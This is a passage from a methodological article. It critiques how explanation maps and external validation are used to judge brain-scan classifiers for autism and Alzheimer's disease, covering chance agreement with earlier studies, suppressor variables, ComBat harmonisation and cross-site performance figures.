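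There is a reasonable argument for counting a match as evidence. A classifier that exploits a scanner quirk or head movement would not obviously rely on the regions that the condition alters, so if its map highlights those regions, it is more likely to have learned something about the condition. The match is stronger evidence when the earlier findings come from a different method, such as measuring gene activity in brain tissue, because head movement during a scan can't affect them. A familiar map also gives a clinician something to check. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a radiologist who would probably trust an AI's cancer diagnosis on learning that it relied on the same tissue the radiologist had identified.

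### How often a match happens by chance

Suppose earlier studies have reported 60% of the brain's regions as altered in a condition. Ten regions picked at random will include six of these on average. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%, and the chance of at least five is 83%. At least nine of the ten would have to match for the probability of doing so by luck to fall below 5%.

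The 60% is an assumption, but it is plausible because the autism literature implicates so many brain regions. The introduction to the Plymouth article links autism to the frontal cortex, the temporal cortex, the amygdala, the cerebellum, the primary sensory cortex and two large networks. The article's lists of top regions include parts of every lobe, the thalamus and the cerebellum. The amygdala is on none of these lists, and the article does not discuss its absence.

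Other loose rules make a match even easier. Studies report both unusually strong and unusually weak connections in autism, so a highlighted connection agrees with some earlier finding whether it is stronger or weaker than usual. Researchers can also link a region to a symptom through its function. *A novel approach for ASD recognition based on graph attention networks* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) links the fusiform gyrus to difficulty recognising faces, the orbitofrontal cortex to social difficulties, the visual cortex to sensitivity to what people see, and the motor cortex to poor coordination. Each link is plausible, but autism affects perception, movement, language and social life, and nearly every part of the cortex has a role in at least one of these.

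### What a match does to the odds

The value of a match depends on how much more often it happens with a good classifier than with a bad one. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if the marker is true ÷ chance of a match if it is an artefact)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a true marker would match the literature 95% of the time and an artefact 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. A reader who thought the classifier had a 50% chance of having found a true marker should raise that estimate to about 54%. Agreement with the literature is strong evidence only if artefacts rarely produce it.

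| Chance that an artefact matches | Belief in a true marker after a match (50% before) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

With the figures in the first row, a failure to match would be more informative than a match, because it would lower the reader's belief from 50% to 20%. Readers seldom see such failures because researchers choose which earlier studies to cite after seeing the map, and a team whose map made no sense would probably change the model before publishing.

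### When earlier studies share the fault

A classifier that relies on an artefact can agree with earlier studies by luck or, worse, because those studies contain the same artefact. For example, an autism classifier that detected only head movement could agree with the many studies that report weak long-distance brain connections, and some of those studies were probably measuring movement too.

Reused data cause a similar problem, because many studies of connectivity in autism used the same ABIDE scans as the classifiers. If ABIDE's autistic participants happen to differ from its controls in a way unrelated to autism, a new map from ABIDE will tend to match the earlier ones, and agreement with many papers based on those scans would not show that the difference comes from autism.

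Gene studies avoid both faults, so they are the best part of the Plymouth team's case. The study the team cites found the most abnormal gene activity in the primary visual cortex, the region at the top of the team's lists. But the fMRI signal in visual areas also changes when people close their eyes or doze. If autistic participants did either more or less often than the others, a classifier could use that difference, and its map would mark the visual cortex for a reason unrelated to genes.

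### Why a healthy region can carry a large weight

A region on the map need not contain any sign of the condition, though the argument so far has assumed that it does. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using an example with two measurement channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance.

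| Person | Signal | Heartbeat | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| With the condition | 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Without it | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Without it | −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

Channel 2 has the same values in both groups, so it cannot tell them apart by itself. Channel 1 alone does poorly because no cut-off separates 4 and −2 from 2 and −4. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 removes the heartbeat and classifies everyone correctly. The best classifier therefore gives the two channels equally large weights, 1 and −1. A researcher who took the size of a weight as a sign of disease would wrongly conclude that the condition affects both channels.

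Statisticians call a variable like channel 2 a suppressor. Such a variable has no relation to the diagnosis, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues also built a case in which channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1. In that case, the correlation with the diagnosis is 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2 and 0.92 for the best combination of the two.

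For linear classifiers, the same paper recommends mapping each channel's covariance with the classifier's output instead of its weight. In the second example, the weights are 1 and 2, the covariance between the channels is −0.30 and the variance of channel 2 is 0.15. Channel 2's covariance with the output is therefore −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2, which is zero, so the useless channel no longer appears on the map.

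Modern explanation methods do not remove the problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-variable problem of this kind and showed that gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP as usually computed all assign some importance to the suppressor. Tests that delete an input or shuffle its values between people, which many researchers use to check whether a map is faithful, do the same. Looking only at the top-ranked inputs doesn't help, because the suppressor can rank first. The few methods that assigned it no importance all used the statistics of the training data as well as the model.

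Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give an ordinary clinical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts each reading for age. An explanation method will then list age as important, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age. The same thing happens with brain scans when a classifier adjusts the size of the hippocampus for overall brain size.

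This weakens the argument from agreement. A region on the map may match the literature even though the classifier uses it only to cancel noise. A sound classifier may also highlight regions that nobody has linked to the condition, so a mismatch is weaker evidence against it than the odds calculation implied. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that doctors can't straightforwardly use such maps to confirm or reject a model.

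It is uncertain how much suppressors distort real brain maps. The mathematical results concern two variables and a linear rule, and Wilming and colleagues say that non-linear cases need further work. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same fault in a range of methods on simulated data, but cautions that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. It recommends that researchers run realistic simulations for their own kind of data.

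Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, did this for structural MRI. They took slices from scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each, all round or all irregular. A network had to tell the two types apart. Because they knew where the lesions were, they could count how many of a map's brightest pixels fell inside the lesions. They compared the results with those from untrained networks and from simple filters that trace the edges in an image.

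Nearly all the networks were more than 90% accurate, but explanation methods applied to the same network differed greatly in quality. Networks first trained on ordinary photographs classified the lesions more accurately than networks first trained on brain scans, but their maps appeared to contain more stray anatomy. As in the fMRI tests by McClure and colleagues, higher accuracy did not guarantee a better map. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same artificial lesions to study how to reduce these errors.

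### Autism maps across sites and models

If a map shows real features of autism, similar regions should appear when researchers repeat the analysis at another site. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tried this with 264 children aged 12 or under from five ABIDE sites. They divided each brain into 200 regions and trained a network with selection layers that keep the regions it gives the most attention. Accuracy was 74.1% across all sites combined and between 70.0% and 87.5% at single sites, which had only 40 to 84 children each.

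The five site lists contain 74 different regions, and 59 appear at only one site. Four appear at all five sites, and another four at every site except New York, the largest. If each site had picked its regions at random, we would expect almost none to appear at all five, so chance is unlikely to explain the overlap. The authors suggest that the shared regions may matter for diagnosis whatever the population or scanning method.

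A software fault may also explain which regions recur. The eight recurring regions are numbers 40 to 47, and the University of Michigan's list has every number from 32 to 47, followed by 57, 58 and 59. The numbers are only labels in a brain atlas. Region 40 is in the right fusiform gyrus, 41 in the left orbitofrontal cortex, 44 in the left thalamus and 45 in the left posterior cingulate cortex. There is no biological reason for autism to affect scattered regions with consecutive numbers. A software fault could produce this pattern, for example if the program renumbered the regions after discarding most of them and the researchers read the new numbers as the old ones.

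Shuffling the order of the regions and rerunning the code would show whether the numbering produced the list, which the published lists can't show. The article doesn't mention the run of numbers, and it reports that the recurring regions correspond well with previous research. If the numbering did produce the list, the comparison with earlier research failed to reveal that a software fault had chosen the eight regions.

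Comparing different models has a similar weakness. In *Counterfactual Functional Connectomes for Neurological Classifier Selection*, Vercheval, Benčević and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 871 scans from ABIDE I. They then used another network to produce counterfactuals, which are realistic versions of a person's brain connections altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. The counterfactuals for the three classifiers were very similar, and some of the changes agreed with earlier autism research. The researchers took the similarity as evidence that all three classifiers were robust. But the classifiers' accuracies were 65%, 66% and 67%, and all three were trained on the same people's scans, so a confound in those scans could have affected all of them.

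| Study | People | Accuracy | Regions or networks singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth study | 884 from ABIDE I | 98.2% | Visual cortex, angular gyrus |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | 264 children from ABIDE | 74.1% | Fusiform gyrus, orbitofrontal cortex, thalamus and others |
| Vercheval and colleagues | 871 from ABIDE I | 65–67% | Links from the middle frontal gyrus to the angular gyrus and insula |

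All three papers report agreement with earlier research, though they highlight mostly different brain regions and report classifier accuracies ranging from 65% to 98%. A reader therefore can't use that agreement to decide which of these classifiers to trust.

In *Explaining deep learning-based representations of resting state functional connectivity data*, Kim, Ravid and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to compress and rebuild the brain connectivity data of people from the autism imaging competition. They did not train a classifier or give the network anyone's diagnosis. When they compared the autistic and non-autistic groups, using data adjusted for site, age and sex, they found differences in the ventral attention network, which responds to unexpected events, and in the network for sensation and movement.

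Some of this variety may be real. Connectivity differs widely from one autistic person to another, which the Plymouth article describes as the "idiosyncratic brain". Vercheval and colleagues also found that the changes needed to reverse a classification varied widely between people. If so, there may be no single autism pattern for a map to match, and a literature search will usually find some study that fits the map.

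### Alzheimer's disease has a pattern to compare with

The argument is stronger for Alzheimer's disease, because many independent studies have found shrinkage in the same places, above all the hippocampus. But *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* noted in 2019 that earlier teams had mostly judged by eye that their networks focused on the hippocampus, the amygdala or the ventricles.

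Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, measured agreement with earlier research instead of judging it by impression. They trained networks on scans from 250 ADNI participants with Alzheimer's disease and 252 healthy ones. The best network was 87% accurate in cross-validation. To compare with the networks' heatmaps, they built a map of Alzheimer's shrinkage from 77 earlier analyses of 3,817 people. None of those analyses had used ADNI, which avoids the problem of reused data. A statistical rule determined the map, so the researchers could not choose convenient studies to cite afterwards.

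They measured the match with the Dice overlap, which is twice the volume shared by two maps divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 0 for maps that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones. Integrated Gradients scored 0.550, a combination of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM scored 0.540, and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation scored 0.502. The weights of a simple linear classifier scored 0.479. If two maps are the same size, an overlap of 0.55 means 55% of each lies inside the other.

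These are the best scores from a wide search. For every method, the researchers tried 17 levels of smoothing, including none, and 50 cut-offs for what counts as highlighted, then reported the best match among the 850 resulting maps. Their reason was sensible: the reference map is itself smoothed by an unknown amount. But a search this wide would also raise the score of a meaningless map, and they didn't run the same search on a random map or on one from a network trained on shuffled diagnoses. The linear classifier comes closest to a baseline. Its unsmoothed map covered most of the grey matter, yet after heavy smoothing it scored only 0.07 below the best method.

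A simulation in the same paper suggests how high the overlap score could go. The researchers brightened the hippocampus in half of 10,000 artificial scans and trained networks to detect the change. In the more realistic version, based on 250 people, the best overlap with the hippocampus was 0.80. An overlap of 0.55 on real scans is therefore moderate, and it is good evidence that the network had learned something about Alzheimer's shrinkage. A shared confound looks unlikely to explain the overlap, because patients and controls in ADNI had nearly the same average age and patients in the earlier studies were less than two years older than their controls.

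McClure and colleagues point out that comparing a map with reference images assumes the reference already contains everything useful, so a network that found a new sign of disease would score lower for it. A reference built from groups also can't show whether the map for a single patient is right.

The network separated people with dementia from healthy people but did not predict decline in people with MCI. A classifier that detected shrinkage but could not predict how soon dementia would follow might match the reference just as well.

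### A correct map does not measure errors

A classifier could measure the hippocampus and flag anyone whose hippocampus is below a certain size. Its map would correctly mark the hippocampus as the region it used. But ageing and other diseases also shrink the hippocampus, so the classifier would flag some people who don't have Alzheimer's disease. Their maps would look the same as those of people it flagged correctly, and a doctor who checked the highlighted region would find real shrinkage in both groups.

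Moving the cut-off changes how many patients the classifier misses and how many healthy people it flags, but not which region it uses. Studying the map therefore can't establish the classifier's sensitivity or specificity.

### What maps can do

Supporters of explanation maps make claims that don't depend on agreement with the literature. Munroe and colleagues say the maps let developers find cases where a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, scientists look for regions involved in a disease, and clinicians check a prediction and discuss it with the patient.

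There is good evidence that a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons. In a well-known case, a heatmap showed that an image-recognition program identified horses by a watermark on the photographs. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in brain scans. The study used 990 ADNI scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people, matched for age and sex, and kept all of each person's scans in the same part of the data split. The network was 71.1% accurate on whole-head images and 81.6% accurate after software had removed the skull.

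The network's heatmaps were brightest along the edge of the brain, where the software had cut away the skull. To test whether the network needed the tissue inside, the researchers converted each image to pure black and white, which erased the contrast between grey and white matter. Accuracy on the images without skulls was still between 78.1% and 81.6%, depending on the threshold used to separate black from white. The network relied mostly on the brain's shape and volume, especially its outline, which the processing software had sharpened.

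The map raised the suspicion that the classifier relied on the brain's outline, which was then tested with the black-and-white images. Comparing the map with earlier neuroscience might have missed the problem, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and a map of its outline could therefore seem plausible. The outline may even reflect a real sign of the disease, but another hospital's software could remove the skull from scans differently and change the classifier's answers.

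Maps are therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Researchers can test why a map highlights an unexpected region, and may find that it is only a suppressor, but they tend to stop investigating when the highlighted region is one they expected. Wilming and colleagues warn that a pathologist looking at a map may search for familiar patterns and ignore the rest, so that developers and doctors confirm each other's mistaken beliefs.

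The claim about new hypotheses is also fair as long as researchers treat the results as hypotheses. The Plymouth result gives a reason to study the visual cortex in autism with new participants, but the same scans can't also be evidence for the hypothesis.

### Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Clinicians might use explanations to reject bad predictions, and researchers can test this by randomly choosing which clinicians see the explanations. In a 2023 *JAMA* experiment, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

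| AI shown to the clinicians | Change in accuracy without a heatmap | Change with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The researchers had built systematic errors into the biased model, for example by having it predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Heatmaps should have helped clinicians notice these errors, but they recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians were reading X-rays, which they do routinely, and the diseases often leave visible signs.

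An autism classifier would make the task harder, because the clinician could only compare the highlighted region with the literature, and a bad classifier could easily highlight a region that earlier studies link to autism. To learn whether explanations help in memory clinics, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with MCI patients whose outcomes they know, and include predictions they know to be wrong.

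### A match that an artefact could fail

Agreement would count for more if researchers made it harder to achieve. Before training the model, they could name a few regions and the expected direction of change in each, based on studies that used other participants and preferably other methods. If they named five of 116 regions, the chance that a random top ten would include at least three of them is about 0.4%. In the earlier example, a random top ten was almost certain to include at least one match.

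Comparing the map with random regions is too weak a test, however, because real artefacts affect particular parts of the brain. The researchers should also draw maps from classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, and from classifiers trained to predict head movement, age and scanning site. If the map for head movement matches the five named regions as well as the map for autism does, the match is not evidence that the classifier detects autism. Every map must go through the same smoothing and choice of cut-offs, so that searching through 850 versions does not favour the autism map.

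Researchers need to check for suppressors separately. For a linear classifier, they can apply the correction by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues. For a neural network, they can add an artificial signal to real scans, as Oliveira and colleagues did, and see whether their explanation method finds it without marking healthy tissue.

Then they should repeat the analysis at each site and publish the full list of regions, so that others can count how many recur and notice oddities such as consecutive numbers. Finally, they should redraw the map using people from a different collection, scanned on other machines, without changing the named regions or the cut-offs. An Alzheimer's classifier could probably pass much of this test, but for autism, researchers would first have to agree on which five regions to name.

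## Testing at hospitals and scanners the model has not seen

Researchers who have a second set of scans for redrawing a map can also test the classifier more directly by applying it to the new people and counting its errors. This is external validation, provided that the model stays unchanged and the people come from sites or cohorts that played no part in building it. A classifier that relies on one hospital's scanner or recruitment will usually do worse at another hospital, so external validation can expose a fault even when the map looks plausible. It can miss problems that many sites share, such as the tendency of autistic participants to move more in the scanner.

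### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

| Design | What differs from the training data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one site out of a shared dataset | Scanner, protocol, local recruitment | Every site joined the same collection, and researchers may have worked with it for years |
| Test on a later release of the same project | People, often newer scanners | Similar recruitment rules, and some people may be in both releases |
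| Test on an independent cohort | Also the country, the recruitment rules and the clinicians who made the diagnoses | The developers run the test and can still adjust the threshold or processing |
| An independent team tests a locked model | Also the people who make the choices | Costly and rare |

A model is locked when its developers have fixed its weights, processing steps, rule for unusable scans and threshold before the new scans arrive. Developers reset the threshold more often than the other parts.

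Stratifying by site is easy to confuse with leaving a site out. In a stratified split, every site contributes people to the training, validation and test groups. *Beyond Anatomy* splits 400 ABIDE participants this way, with 280 for training, 60 for validation and 60 for testing, and states that the test participants come from sites the model has already seen. It puts typical ABIDE accuracy under strict cross-site testing at 60% to 70%.

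In leave-one-site-out testing, researchers train a model on all sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat this for every site. For ABIDE I, *PsyDrift* (2026) averages the AUCs of 20 site samples (a few of the 17 sites contributed more than one), giving each sample equal weight. For each external cohort, it pools all participants and calculates a single AUC. It warns that the two figures are not interchangeable.

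| | Scores of autistic people | Scores of the others | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Site B | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Both sites pooled | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.75 |

The ranking is perfect within each site, so the average of the site AUCs is 1. But everyone at site B scores 0.4 lower than the matching person at site A, and in the pooled data the autistic person scores higher in only 12 of 16 pairs. A threshold of 0.35 would flag everyone at site A and nobody at site B. The average of the site AUCs does not reflect this difference between sites, which would be a problem for a company selling one product with one threshold.

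Results for single sites also vary widely by chance. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) reports higher accuracy than three earlier models at 12 of 17 sites, with uneven results at some of the smaller ones. At a site with 30 people, a classifier whose true accuracy is 70% could easily score from 54% to 86%.

Testing on a second release works only if researchers remove the people who appear in both. Mellema and colleagues report no such step, so the overlap suspected earlier could include up to 40% of their 1,806 "external" participants. They also retrained the model on a tenth of each ABIDE collection, which raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.93 on ABIDE I and from 0.79 to 0.90 on ABIDE II. The higher AUCs apply to a tool that each hospital would have to retrain with its own diagnosed patients.

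### Site effects and harmonisation

The same brain gives different measurements on different scanners. The strength of the magnet, the length of the scan, the software version and the instruction to keep the eyes open or closed can all change the measurements. Sites may also recruit differently, with one enrolling adults through a clinic and another enrolling teenagers through schools. Harmonisation should remove the scanner's effect without removing real differences between people.

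The most widely used method is ComBat, which researchers borrowed from genetics. For each measurement, it estimates how far a site's readings are shifted and how widely they are spread compared with other sites. It combines information across measurements so that a small site doesn't get an extreme correction. Then it applies this formula:

corrected reading = expected reading + (actual reading − expected reading − site shift) ÷ site spread

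The expected reading is the average for people of the same age and sex, and often the same diagnosis. Including the diagnosis is reasonable for training data, but in test data it lets participants' diagnoses influence their own readings.

Suppose a connection averages 0.30 in typical people and 0.20 in autistic people, and a site has no shift but twice the usual spread. The correction halves each reading's distance from its group's average. If a typical person and an autistic person at this site both have a reading of 0.40, the typical person's becomes 0.30 + 0.10 ÷ 2 = 0.35 and the autistic person's becomes 0.20 + 0.20 ÷ 2 = 0.30. The correction has separated two identical readings in the direction the classifier expects. At a site with less spread than usual, it would separate them in the opposite direction, so the net effect on accuracy is hard to predict. A hospital also could not apply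 this correction to a new patient without already knowing the diagnosis.

Leaving out the diagnosis makes the correction depend on the mix of people at each site. With the same averages, a research site where half the participants are autistic has a mean of 0.25, while a clinic with an identical scanner, where 80% are autistic, has a mean of 0.22. ComBat would treat the gap of 0.03 as a scanner effect and remove it. That gap is almost a third of the true difference between autistic and typical people. If every test site has the same balance of groups as the training data, the correction aligns the sites and the threshold falls in the right place, but a clinic that sees whoever is referred can't count on having that balance.

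A cleaner approach is to scan the same volunteers at every site. If the same brain connection in one person measures 0.30 at one hospital and 0.36 at another, the gap can't come from differences in who each hospital recruited. Averaging over several volunteers reduces ordinary day-to-day variation. The drawbacks are travel, cost, and the need to repeat the scans after a major scanner upgrade.

*NormMoX* (2026) instead describes each person by how far their brain differs from a fixed model of the typical brain, and a new site needs to supply only its own controls. This avoids using patients' diagnoses, but a hospital would still have to recruit and scan healthy volunteers of the right ages before testing its first patient.

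### The international autism competition

For their 2018 competition, Traut and colleagues released scans from 1,150 people, 549 of them autistic, and kept scans from another 967 people, 398 of them autistic, hidden on a server. Entrants uploaded code, which the server trained on the public data, and saw only their cross-validated score. Scores on the hidden scans decided the prizes. The organisers received 589 submissions from 61 teams.

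As the competition went on, scores rose more on the public data than on the hidden data. Traut and colleagues report that models with a public AUC above 0.8 did not keep that score on the hidden data, while those between 0.6 and 0.8 predicted the hidden group equally well. Deep networks overfitted badly. The entries that kept their performance on the hidden data mostly combined their signals with simple linear methods.

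The organisers also gave entrants a basic working model that divided the brain into 39 regions. Switching it to an atlas of 249 regions raised its AUC from 0.716 to 0.790. The best entry reached 0.799, less than 0.01 above the basic model with the 249-region atlas.

The organisers' combined predictor had an AUC of 0.80, but this is not quite an external result because most of the hidden participants came from ABIDE, whose sites were also in the public data. The other 191 came from the Robert Debré Hospital in Paris, which used a weaker magnet than all the other sites. Models did slightly better on this group, with a median AUC of 0.809 against 0.768 for the ABIDE participants. This is encouraging, but the hospital had also contributed 56 people to ABIDE II, so its scanner may not have been new to the models. The organisers also chose the ten best entries by their scores on the hidden participants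 and then tested the combination on the same people, which probably raised its AUC a little.

After the competition closed, the organisers tested the combined predictor on people from EU-AIMS, a European autism project, and the AUC fell to 0.72. They suspect that differences in IQ caused the drop but did not test this. The models kept roughly the same order as before, so results on the hidden data had predicted the models' ranking well, but not their performance elsewhere. Because the organisers, rather than the developers, held the data and ran the code, this is the closest autism research has come to the strongest design.

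The organisers also removed the most important brain regions and retrained the models, and accuracy stayed high even with half of those regions gone. Classifiers with quite different explanation maps could therefore score about the same.

### A Japanese classifier tested abroad

Few autism classifiers are tested on data outside ABIDE, a public dataset. Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable and transportable resting-state neural signatures*, cite a count in which 93% of classification studies used it. They argue that testing on held-out ABIDE sites may not be enough, because it repeats the analysis on the same data.

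They trained their own classifier on 730 Japanese adults, 180 of them autistic. It took as input the 71,631 connections between 379 brain regions and used LASSO, a form of logistic regression that sets most weights to zero. They trained 100 versions on different parts of the data, averaged the outputs, and classified a person as autistic if the average was above 0.5. Then they applied this combined classifier to five other groups.

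| Group tested | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese adults used for development (cross-validated) | 76% | 0.84 |
| New Japanese adults | 72% | 0.78 |
| ABIDE adults, from the US and Belgium | 62% | 0.70 |
| Adolescents | 66% | 0.71 |
| Healthy Brain Network, mostly children and adolescents | 62% | 0.70 |
| Children under 12 | 61% | 0.66 |

All five external results were better than chance, which is notable in the children's case because the model was trained on adults. But among the ABIDE adults, its sensitivity was 67% and its specificity 58%. In a clinic where half the patients are autistic, 61% of its positive results would be correct.

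Even these figures may be too high, because the team harmonised the test groups with ComBat and included the diagnosis as a covariate, the practice described above. Without harmonisation, the AUC was 0.64 for the ABIDE adults and 0.75 for the new Japanese adults. Itahashi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that harmonisation is necessary, which may be right. But a hospital couldn't harmonise this way for an undiagnosed patient, so the lower figures are probably closer to what a clinic would get.

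They also ran the classifier on people with other conditions. It flagged 58% of 62 people with ADHD and 56% of those with schizophrenia. In the new Japanese sample it flagged 63% of autistic adults, so a positive result would barely help a clinician choose between autism and ADHD. They treat the overlap as a finding about shared biology, which is a fair research question, but the overlap is a serious defect in a diagnostic tool.

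The classifier's explanation is better supported than most. Of the 141 connections that mattered to the classifier, 41 (29%) differed between autistic and typical people in the same direction in all six datasets, compared with 10% of all connections. The team also linked the important connections to symptom scores, and linked the regions they join to dopamine and serotonin, which earlier autism research had implicated. Yet the classifier mislabels more than a third of the adults in ABIDE, so an autism map can recur across countries and agree with the literature even when the classifier behind it is often wrong.

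### Newer autism tests

Results from 2026 are similar. *M2LG-DG* (2026) describes a method built for depression, which its developers retrained on ABIDE and tested on two held-out sites with 171 and 61 people. They chose these sites by size before training any model on ABIDE, so they could not pick the sites that gave the best results. Accuracy averaged 65% and AUC 0.72. They used 408 autistic and 476 typical participants and divided the brain into 116 regions, the same numbers as in the University of Plymouth study, which reported 98.2% accuracy without holding out any sites. The participants are probably the same, so differences between them can't explain the 33-point gap.

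*A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* examines an autism pipeline that had reported an accuracy of 0.999. The researchers traced that figure to five kinds of data leakage, removed them all, and then reintroduced each one to measure how much it added. In leave-one-site-out testing on 871 ABIDE participants, a graph network reached an AUC of 0.648 and a simple support vector machine reached 0.679. Combining models brought no detectable improvement. Performance was similar on a locked external cohort.

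In the same study, one network learned more about the individuals it was trained on than about autism. It recognised those people with an AUC of 0.710 and detected autism with an AUC of 0.610.

On current evidence, the AUC for autism at unseen sites is about 0.65 to 0.72, and the highest result is the 0.78 for new Japanese adults. Some teams have not yet tested their biomarkers at other sites. *Group-wise sparse coding for the discovery of functional connectivity-based biomarkers*, a study of children and adolescents, lists external testing, more female participants and a wider range of intellectual and language ability as essential next steps.

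### Models that predict dementia from MCI

Vermeulen, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models*, reviewed models that combine several kinds of information to predict which people with MCI will develop dementia. They screened about 9,000 articles and kept 62 studies.

| Finding | Studies out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Used ADNI | 55 |
| Developed a model and tested it only internally | 47 |
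| Developed a model and tested it externally | 11 |
| Tested an existing model | 4 |
| Reported any measure of calibration | 9 |
| Followed a published reporting guideline | 2 |
| Had a high risk of bias in the analysis | 62 |

The count of 11 externally tested models is generous because Vermeulen and colleagues included studies that trained a model to separate Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition and then tested it on people with MCI. According to their tables, seven of the 11 did this entirely within ADNI, so only four of the new models were tested on people from another cohort.

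They rated bias with PROBAST, a standard checklist for prediction studies. One common reason for a poor rating was that too few people developed dementia for the number of candidate measurements. The checklist's minimum is 20 such people per candidate, and one study had 1.8 million candidates, each a point in the brain image. Many models were also circular, because they used a score such as the Mini-Mental State Examination as a predictor when clinicians had used the same test to decide who had dementia. Someone who starts one point above the cut-off needs only a small drop in score to cross it.

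AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 in the studies with internal testing only, and from 0.74 to 0.87 in those that tested an existing model. Both ranges are probably too high, because the reviewers took the best result from each study and excluded studies where combining sources didn't help. They found no advantage for machine learning over older statistical methods. ADNI's sample is narrow, since 87% of participants are white, 85% have higher education, and the organisers excluded people with certain other illnesses.

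Models often, but not always, perform worse outside the cohort they were built on. One team in the review built a model on ADNI and tested it in Amsterdam, where its concordance index, a version of the AUC that accounts for the timing of dementia, fell from 0.82 to 0.76. An earlier model by the same group, built on the Amsterdam cohort, scored 0.70 there and 0.73 on ADNI.

### Tests of MCI models outside ADNI

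The most informative recent test is in *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a network on 6,856 Western scans from ADNI to separate Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition, then applied it without retraining to 722 Chinese volunteers in Beijing. The volunteers were about ten years younger on average than the people in the training data.

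For distinguishing dementia from normal cognition, the AUC was 0.913 (95% interval 0.883 to 0.940), compared with more than 0.96 in the earlier Western cohorts. Among Chinese participants whose ages matched the training data, it was 0.962, though that group was small. Age therefore seems to explain much of the drop, and the model performed well with a new population and a new scanner.

The network did less well at prognosis. The team followed 124 people with MCI for up to 14 years and grouped them by their first score.

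| First score | Developed Alzheimer's dementia | Not known to have done so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 49 | 33 | 82 |
| Low | 8 | 34 | 42 |
| All | 57 | 67 | 124 |

The network flagged 86% of the people who developed dementia, but also half of those not known to have developed it. A high score raised a person's chance of developing dementia from 46% to 60%, and a low score lowered it to 19%. These results are useful but much less impressive than the paper's headline claim that the model identified 90.5% of high-risk individuals two to three years before diagnosis. That figure is the share of scans flagged among people known to have developed dementia, so it doesn't account for false alarms. It is also based on few scans (19 out of 21 would give 90.5%).

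The model was not fully locked either, because Lu and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best in this cohort, 0.38, and then used it to sort the same people into high and low risk. All the scans came from one machine, and the developers ran the test themselves.

Besides comparing their explanation maps with the literature, the researchers used them to group the patients with dementia into three types, according to the brain regions that raised each person's score. Every patient whom the network had misclassified as healthy belonged to one type, in which the midbrain stood out rather than the hippocampus. The maps helped describe these errors only because clinicians had already diagnosed the patients.

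Yue, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting cognitive decline*, tried to predict an earlier change, from normal cognition to MCI. They trained on ADNI's first phase and tested on the second, after removing people who were in both, and the AUC was 0.70. In 109 people from a Shanghai community study, the scan score combined with clinical measures reached an AUC of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.90), but they appear to have fitted the combination to the same 109 people.

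An external cohort can be too small to measure a model's performance precisely. In *Decoding Choroid Plexus Pathology in Alzheimer's Disease*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the choroid plexus, which makes the brain's fluid, and recruited 150 patients from a Chinese hospital as an external group. Their best model separated dementia from MCI in that group with an AUC of 0.786, but the confidence interval ran from 0.586 to 0.929. That interval is too wide for 150 people, and the published precision, recall and specificity fit a test group of 29, with 10 of 14 patients in one group and 12 of 15 in the other classified correctly.

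### People whose outcome nobody knows

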